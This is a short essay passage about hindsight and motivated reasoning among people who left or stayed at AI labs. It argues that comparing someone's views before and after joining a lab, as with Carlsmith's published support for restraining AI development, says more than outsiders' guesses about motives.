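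Hindsight affects both groups. People who quit have a reason to remember the warning signs as obvious and the colleagues who stayed as deluded, while people who stayed have a reason to think that quitting achieves nothing. Both groups freely made a choice with foreseeable bad consequences, and Kunda's review suggests that people tend to rationalize such choices afterwards.

Even an honest witness can't see another person's motives. Coxon could hear colleagues say that nobody else would act responsibly, but he couldn't know whether they would have believed it at a company that was losing money and far behind. Comparing a person's views before and after they joined a lab is more informative. This is possible for Carlsmith, who published many of his views on AI, including his support for restraining AI development, before he joined Anthropic. He still argued for restraint in 2026, while working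 there.
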